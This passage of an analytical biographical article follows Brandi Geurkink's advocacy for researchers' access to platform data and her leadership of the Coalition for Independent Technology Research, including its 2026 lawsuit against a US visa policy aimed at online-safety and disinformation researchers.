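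The release still had some value. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at NYU, describes the code as heavily redacted but apparently authentic, and notes how unusual it is for a company to reveal something so central to its business. Outsiders could learn from the code, for instance, how large a boost Twitter gave to paying users, which they could not have learned from an API. Researchers could reasonably want both code and data, because each helps answer different questions. Geurkink's claim about Twitter's motive is also much harder to establish than her claim about the lost data.

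Her main complaint still applied in 2026, when the company, now called X, published code again. Researchers told Engadget that the code was still redacted and did not offer useful transparency (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

### Who is allowed to scrape

Geurkink's Fast Company article followed on 18 April 2023. In it, she compared researchers with "social listening" companies such as Brandwatch and Meltwater, which tell brands what people are saying about them online. She wrote that these companies also scrape social media and sell access to their tools for thousands of dollars a month, yet platforms treat them as trusted partners while sending researchers legal threats.

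She suggested that the reason was money. Many social listening companies also pay platforms hundreds of thousands of dollars a month for data through APIs, and their work encourages brands to buy more advertising. In her view, platforms act against commercial scrapers only when the scrapers threaten their profits. She cited Facebook's two-year legal battle with BrandTotal, a marketing company that accused Facebook of trying to squash a smaller competitor.

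A platform could answer that businesses ordinarily treat customers differently from non-customers, and that the paying companies have a contract while the researchers are breaking one. Geurkink named companies that scrape, but gave no example of a platform knowingly allowing it. Courts have also ruled against commercial scrapers. In a case brought by the data company hiQ Labs, a US court held that LinkedIn's user agreement clearly prohibited scraping, and LinkedIn won damages and a permanent injunction. *Web Scraping for Me, But Not for Thee*, a guest post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, reports that breach of contract has become the main legal claim used against scrapers.

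This answers the charge of hypocrisy well but is a weak defence of the terms, because the platforms write them and a company that dislikes scrutiny can prohibit it.

Privacy is the better objection. Geurkink accepted that scraping carries significant privacy risks, especially when the data is not public, but said that platforms used those risks as a pretext for attacking projects they disliked. That may be true, but it does not protect the people whose data is scraped. Someone who described an illness on a public forum ten years ago did not agree to appear in a database, and a researcher's good intentions do not change that. *The Great Scrape*, in the California Law Review, argues that scraping conflicts with the basic principles of privacy law, but also that a complete ban would be undesirable because search engines, journalists and researchers depend on scraping.

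Geurkink's best argument was that legal uncertainty makes privacy worse. It leads people to scrape data in secret, where nobody can check how they handle it, and leaves the platforms' own privacy practices unexamined. A safe harbour with conditions would solve much of this. Without one, she wrote, her team was relying on the hope that Google would find it too embarrassing to shut down RegretsReporter.

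### Reddit

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for access to its data, which AI companies had been using for free to train language models. In January 2024, just after Geurkink started at the Coalition, she and Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, criticised the effects on researchers in a Fast Company article, *Why Reddit’s decision to cut off researchers is bad for its business*. Reddit had promised a free tier and a form for researchers who needed more, but six months later many applicants had heard nothing. Gilbert's lab got an answer only through a personal connection at the company. Researchers could no longer use Pushshift, the largest archive of Reddit posts, so some were relying on unofficial copies of doubtful quality and legality.

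The article appealed to Reddit's self-interest. For example, one study had found that Reddit's ban on discriminatory communities significantly reduced hate speech, and the company then enforced its rules more widely. Reddit had a fair point too, since an archive open to every researcher is also open to every AI company. That is a good reason to vet applicants, but not to leave their applications unanswered. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) cited the article that August in a letter about researchers' access to Reddit.

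Geurkink was more charitable about motives here than she had been about Twitter's code. She told Hendrix that some of these decisions were not meant to keep researchers out, and that platforms had discovered their data was valuable and no law required them to make an exception for public-interest research.

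## Leading the Coalition, 2024 to 2026

The Coalition hired Geurkink in December 2023 as its first employee, and she started work the following month in Berlin. Volunteers had run it until then. She told Hendrix that new funding had paid for the job but did not name the funders.

The Coalition is legally a "fiscally sponsored" project of Aspiration, a San Francisco nonprofit, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the Coalition's case against the US government. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity handles a smaller group's money and paperwork. By March 2026 the Coalition had nearly 500 individual and institutional members in 47 countries, up from about 350 when it announced Geurkink's appointment. Roughly half were outside the United States, whereas almost all the founding members had been American.

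### What she set out to do

In January 2024, Geurkink told Hendrix that the Coalition would focus on supporting researchers under attack, lobbying on behalf of its members, and explaining to the public why independent research matters. She described herself as an organiser of the community and planned to spend much of her time getting people "in a room together or on a Zoom together".

The members' opponents had changed since the Ad Observatory dispute with Facebook. In the United States, politicians and activists were attacking people who studied disinformation. Activist groups used state freedom-of-information laws to demand documents from university researchers on a huge scale, and congressional committees issued subpoenas. Geurkink compared these attacks to the earlier campaign against climate scientists.

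Some of the attacks worked. In 2023 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, which had tracked false claims about elections, and a conservative legal group sued over its research. The observatory lost its funding and its leaders, and then closed. Elon Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a Coalition member, over its research on hate speech, but a judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

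Geurkink argued that such attacks could deter research even when they failed in court, because a researcher who sees a colleague sued may choose a safer subject. She admitted that this chilling effect was very hard to measure, since nobody records the studies that researchers decide not to do. She was particularly worried about junior researchers on insecure contracts, including those who might not have visas to stay in the United States, and two years later visas were the Coalition's main problem.

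From the middle of 2025, the Coalition spent much of its time supporting its members. It held three meetings for European researchers about the new US visa policy, and its leaders advised dozens of members on what the policy meant for their work. The Coalition told the court that it had also planned to train researchers in getting data from platforms and wanted to campaign against cuts to federal research funding, but that supporting members had left it no time for either.

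The Coalition published a survey of the field, *The State of Independent Technology Research*, in August 2025. Surveys like this are good for identifying the problems researchers face but bad for measuring how common those problems are, because people who have had trouble with a platform have more reason to join a group like the Coalition and answer its questions. But fear may also have kept some of the worst cases out of the report. According to the Coalition, some members who were not US citizens were reluctant to share their names and experiences in it.

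### A right to data

Geurkink's main policy position is that the law should guarantee researchers access to platforms' data. "That should just be a right that should already exist," she told Hendrix. She complained that researchers were writing submissions to regulators when they should have been doing research, and she wanted the Coalition to take over the submissions.

Part of her argument was that demand for AI training data had led platforms such as Reddit to charge for their APIs. If she is right, public criticism will not do much to reopen the APIs, because platforms lose revenue when they give researchers free access. A law could still require them to provide it. She also objected that platforms were making these decisions without consulting the users who had written the posts.

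Europe already had such a law, the Digital Services Act. In the summer of 2023, before Geurkink took the job, the Coalition and several other groups advised the European Commission on which public data the platforms should release under it. In January 2024 she announced a plan to audit the platforms' new access programmes, comparing what each company promised with what researchers received.

The gap Geurkink suspected existed in at least one case. In December 2025 the Commission fined X about $140 million under the Act, partly for failing to give researchers access to data. Even with a legal right to data, researchers may have to wait for a regulator to act if a platform refuses access. The US government responded to the fine by trying to deport the head of one of the Coalition's member organisations.

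### *Murthy v. Missouri*

Geurkink believes that researchers should be independent of governments as well as companies. The Coalition defended that position in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case before the US Supreme Court when she took over. Two states and several social media users accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections, and portrayed independent researchers as part of the government's effort.

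In its brief, the Coalition agreed with the plaintiffs that officials may not threaten companies into suppressing speech, but denied that researchers were doing this. A researcher who tells a platform that it is breaking its own rules cannot punish it for ignoring the advice. In Geurkink's view, the plaintiffs were treating many harmless contacts as coercion by adding them together.

She told Hendrix that documents from such lawsuits showed companies largely ignoring the recommendations they received, including those from civil society. She had also credited YouTube Regrets with changing YouTube's policies. The two claims are in slight tension but compatible, because a company that ignores an emailed recommendation may still respond to bad publicity, and neither claim involves coercion by the state.

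In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown the kind of injury that would let them sue. The Court therefore did not decide whether officials had coerced the platforms, or whether the Coalition was right about researchers. Standing was an issue again two years later, when the Coalition itself sued.

### The visa policy

On 28 May 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions on foreigners who were "complicit in censoring Americans". The examples in an internal memorandum, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), included threatening to arrest people for what they did on American platforms and fining platforms that refused to censor. The policy also covered the immediate families of those responsible.

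The State Department first applied it to foreign officials. In July the department revoked the visas of Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court justice who had ordered X to shut down in Brazil, and seven of his fellow judges. On 2 December it reportedly sent consular officers a cable about applicants for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The officers were to look for experience in fact-checking, content moderation, online safety or "combatting misinformation", and to try to find anyone with that experience ineligible.

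The European Union fined X three days later. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, sent Rubio a memo on how to respond, recommending that he declare two permanent US residents deportable. One was Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Rogers's reasons included his support for a petition asking the European Commission to make platforms share data with researchers, a request much like the one Geurkink had been making for years.

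On 23 December Rubio announced action against five people.

| Person | Position | What US officials objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Thierry Breton | Former European Commissioner | A 2024 letter warning Musk about X's duties under EU law |
| Imran Ahmed | Head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate | A report on the main sources of anti-vaccine posts; the centre's support for the Digital Services Act |
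| Clare Melford | Head of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites | A report on hate speech; joining the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation |
| Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg | Heads of HateAid, a German nonprofit | HateAid's work for victims of online abuse, which includes getting posts removed |

The objection to Melford is odd, because Facebook, Google and Twitter had all signed the original version of the same code in 2018.

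Rubio barred all five from the country and said he was ready to add others who did not "reverse course". Ahmed, who lived in the United States, sued, and on Christmas Day a judge in New York temporarily blocked the government from detaining him. Melford had to cancel a trip planned for January.

### The Coalition goes to court

Ahmed's and Melford's organisations belong to the Coalition. It organised an open letter of protest from more than a hundred researchers and supporters, and on 9 March 2026 it sued Rubio, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. Its lawyers came from the legal group Protect Democracy and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and included Alex Abdo, one of the Coalition's four original convenors.

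The Coalition argued that the policy punished people for their opinions, in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague for anyone to know what it prohibited. It also argued that Rubio had exceeded his powers under immigration law. The law lets him exclude people whose presence would seriously harm foreign policy, but generally not for statements that would be lawful in the United States. He can override that protection only by personally deciding that a "compelling" foreign policy interest is at stake. When Congress wrote the rule, it gave the example of the former Shah of Iran, whose arrival could endanger Americans abroad.

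Geurkink said in the announcement of the case (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2026) that researchers were afraid for themselves and their families. She added that, with AI changing people's lives so quickly, "we need independent researchers more than ever". The announcement also said that the government had barred "several Coalition members", which was an overstatement, as the complaint identifies two, both leaders of member organisations.

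She also gave the court a written declaration, which became the main evidence of harm to the Coalition. The Coalition had stopped holding events in the United States because members abroad were afraid to travel there. Some foreign members living in the United States had skipped its September 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared they would not get back in. One member asked the Coalition to take their name off its website. For 2026, the group planned two summits, one in the United States and one abroad, at an extra cost of tens of thousands of dollars.

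Members who were US citizens changed their behaviour too. Rebekah Tromble, a co-founder, gave up much of her research on disinformation and harassment because she did not want to put the foreign students she worked with at risk. She also turned down at least six speaking invitations.

*Amicus Briefs Say Trump Immigration Policy Chills Researchers’ Speech* (Bhatti and Muchhal, 2026) summarises the briefs that three groups filed in support of the Coalition. The Integrity Institute's brief dealt with the platforms' own safety staff, who remove scams and images of child abuse as well as misinformation. The Institute argued that companies need foreign staff who understand other countries, so the immigration policy could make the platforms worse.

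### The government's case

The government said that it was defending free speech. It argued that foreign officials were using their powers to make American companies suppress Americans' speech, and that the United States did not have to welcome those officials or the people who helped them. At the hearing on 13 May, the government's lawyer said that someone who only advocated content moderation, and was not involved in a foreign government's censorship, had "nothing to fear from this policy".

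The government also argued that the courts should not intervene. It said the May policy covered only visas, and that Rubio's decision to deport Ahmed was a separate, individual one. It also said that judges traditionally defer to the government on immigration, and that the Coalition had no standing because any harm came from its members' own choices. Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026) reported in May that the government wanted the judge to dismiss the case for that reason.

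This position is defensible when applied to foreign officials. A Brazilian judge can order an American company to ban someone's account, and the US government can reasonably object if that person is an American speaking lawfully at home. It was difficult to explain how the same objection applied to Ahmed, Melford and the leaders of HateAid.

### Boasberg's ruling

Chief Judge James Boasberg ruled for the Coalition on 14 July 2026. He first rejected the government's claim that visas and deportations were separate matters, because the government had publicly described the actions as one campaign. Rubio had written that his decision on Ahmed was based on the objectives of the May policy, and Rogers had told Congress that Ahmed was one of the policy's "targets".

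On standing, Boasberg found that the policy had damaged the Coalition's own work. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that a group cannot create an injury by spending money to oppose a policy it dislikes. Boasberg decided that this case was different because the Coalition was spending money to keep its existing activities going. His reasoning is convincing for the second summit, which the Coalition would not otherwise have needed, but less so for the time it spent on public protest, which it also listed among the resources it had used.

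He also considered laws that keep district judges out of individual deportation cases. As an organization, the Coalition has no visa and cannot be deported, so it could not raise its objections in a deportation hearing. It was challenging the policy rather than any decision about a particular person.

Boasberg then considered what the policy punished. The December cable listed ordinary jobs in research, fact-checking and online safety, and the government had not connected the four nonprofit leaders to any use of a foreign state's power. When Boasberg asked about this at the hearing, the government's lawyer said he lacked the full records and that judging the policy by those five cases would be unfair. Boasberg was unimpressed because the State Department itself had announced those cases as examples of the policy at work.

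He noted that a foreigner who wanted platforms to remove less content had no comparable reason to worry. The government was therefore favouring one side of a public debate, which the First Amendment almost never allows. Calling the other side's work "censorship" did not change that. He thought the policy would probably fail even under the more lenient test the government wanted for immigration cases.

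The hardest part of the ruling was weighing the policy's unconstitutional uses against its legitimate ones, because a court can block a whole policy under the First Amendment only if the unconstitutional uses are substantial by comparison. Boasberg accepted that the government could act against foreign officials who coerce American platforms, and said that at least the Brazilian case fitted that description. He called Breton's "at most a closer case". Counting only the people named, the policy had hit nine foreign officials (eight Brazilian judges and Breton) and four nonprofit leaders.

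Boasberg answered that the cable applied to every H-1B applicant with the kind of experience it targeted, and that each refusal also hurt the American institutions the applicant worked with. This is a good answer, but it relies heavily on a document the government had never released. The government acknowledged that the cable existed, but the court knew its contents from an NPR report.

The government also argued that the Coalition had waited too long to sue, since Rubio had announced the policy in May 2025. Boasberg replied that the threat became much clearer in December 2025. The cable and the entry bans support his point, but according to the Coalition's evidence, it had stopped holding events in the United States the previous summer.

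### The stay and after

Boasberg suspended the policy for as long as the case lasts by issuing a stay, which removes a policy's legal force without ordering officials to do anything. This mattered because Congress has barred lower courts from issuing orders that "enjoin or restrain" the deportation laws, and an appeals court had ruled three weeks earlier that a stay does neither. A stay could also protect everyone affected by the policy, not just the Coalition's members.

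The ruling was preliminary. Boasberg found that the Coalition was likely to win on its First Amendment claim, and did not consider whether the policy was too vague. He also did not decide whether any of the five people could enter or stay in the country. He refused a separate request to stop the government from retaliating against members or using the lawsuit's information against them, because he thought the request was too broad and the danger too hypothetical once he had suspended the policy.

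In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026), Geurkink, still executive director, welcomed the decision and said it would prevent the government from using "immigration threats to intimidate and censor independent researchers". This prediction is slightly too optimistic, because the stay suspended one policy and Boasberg acknowledged that the members' fear of other kinds of retaliation would remain.

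The two sides soon disagreed about what the stay covered. The Coalition asked Boasberg to clarify it on 17 August, and the government opposed the request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's docket for *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. He granted part of the request on 1 October and asked for further arguments on the rest. On 4 November he ruled for the Coalition again, confirming that the stay included a disputed "paragraph 8". The docket does not describe that paragraph and lists no appeal.
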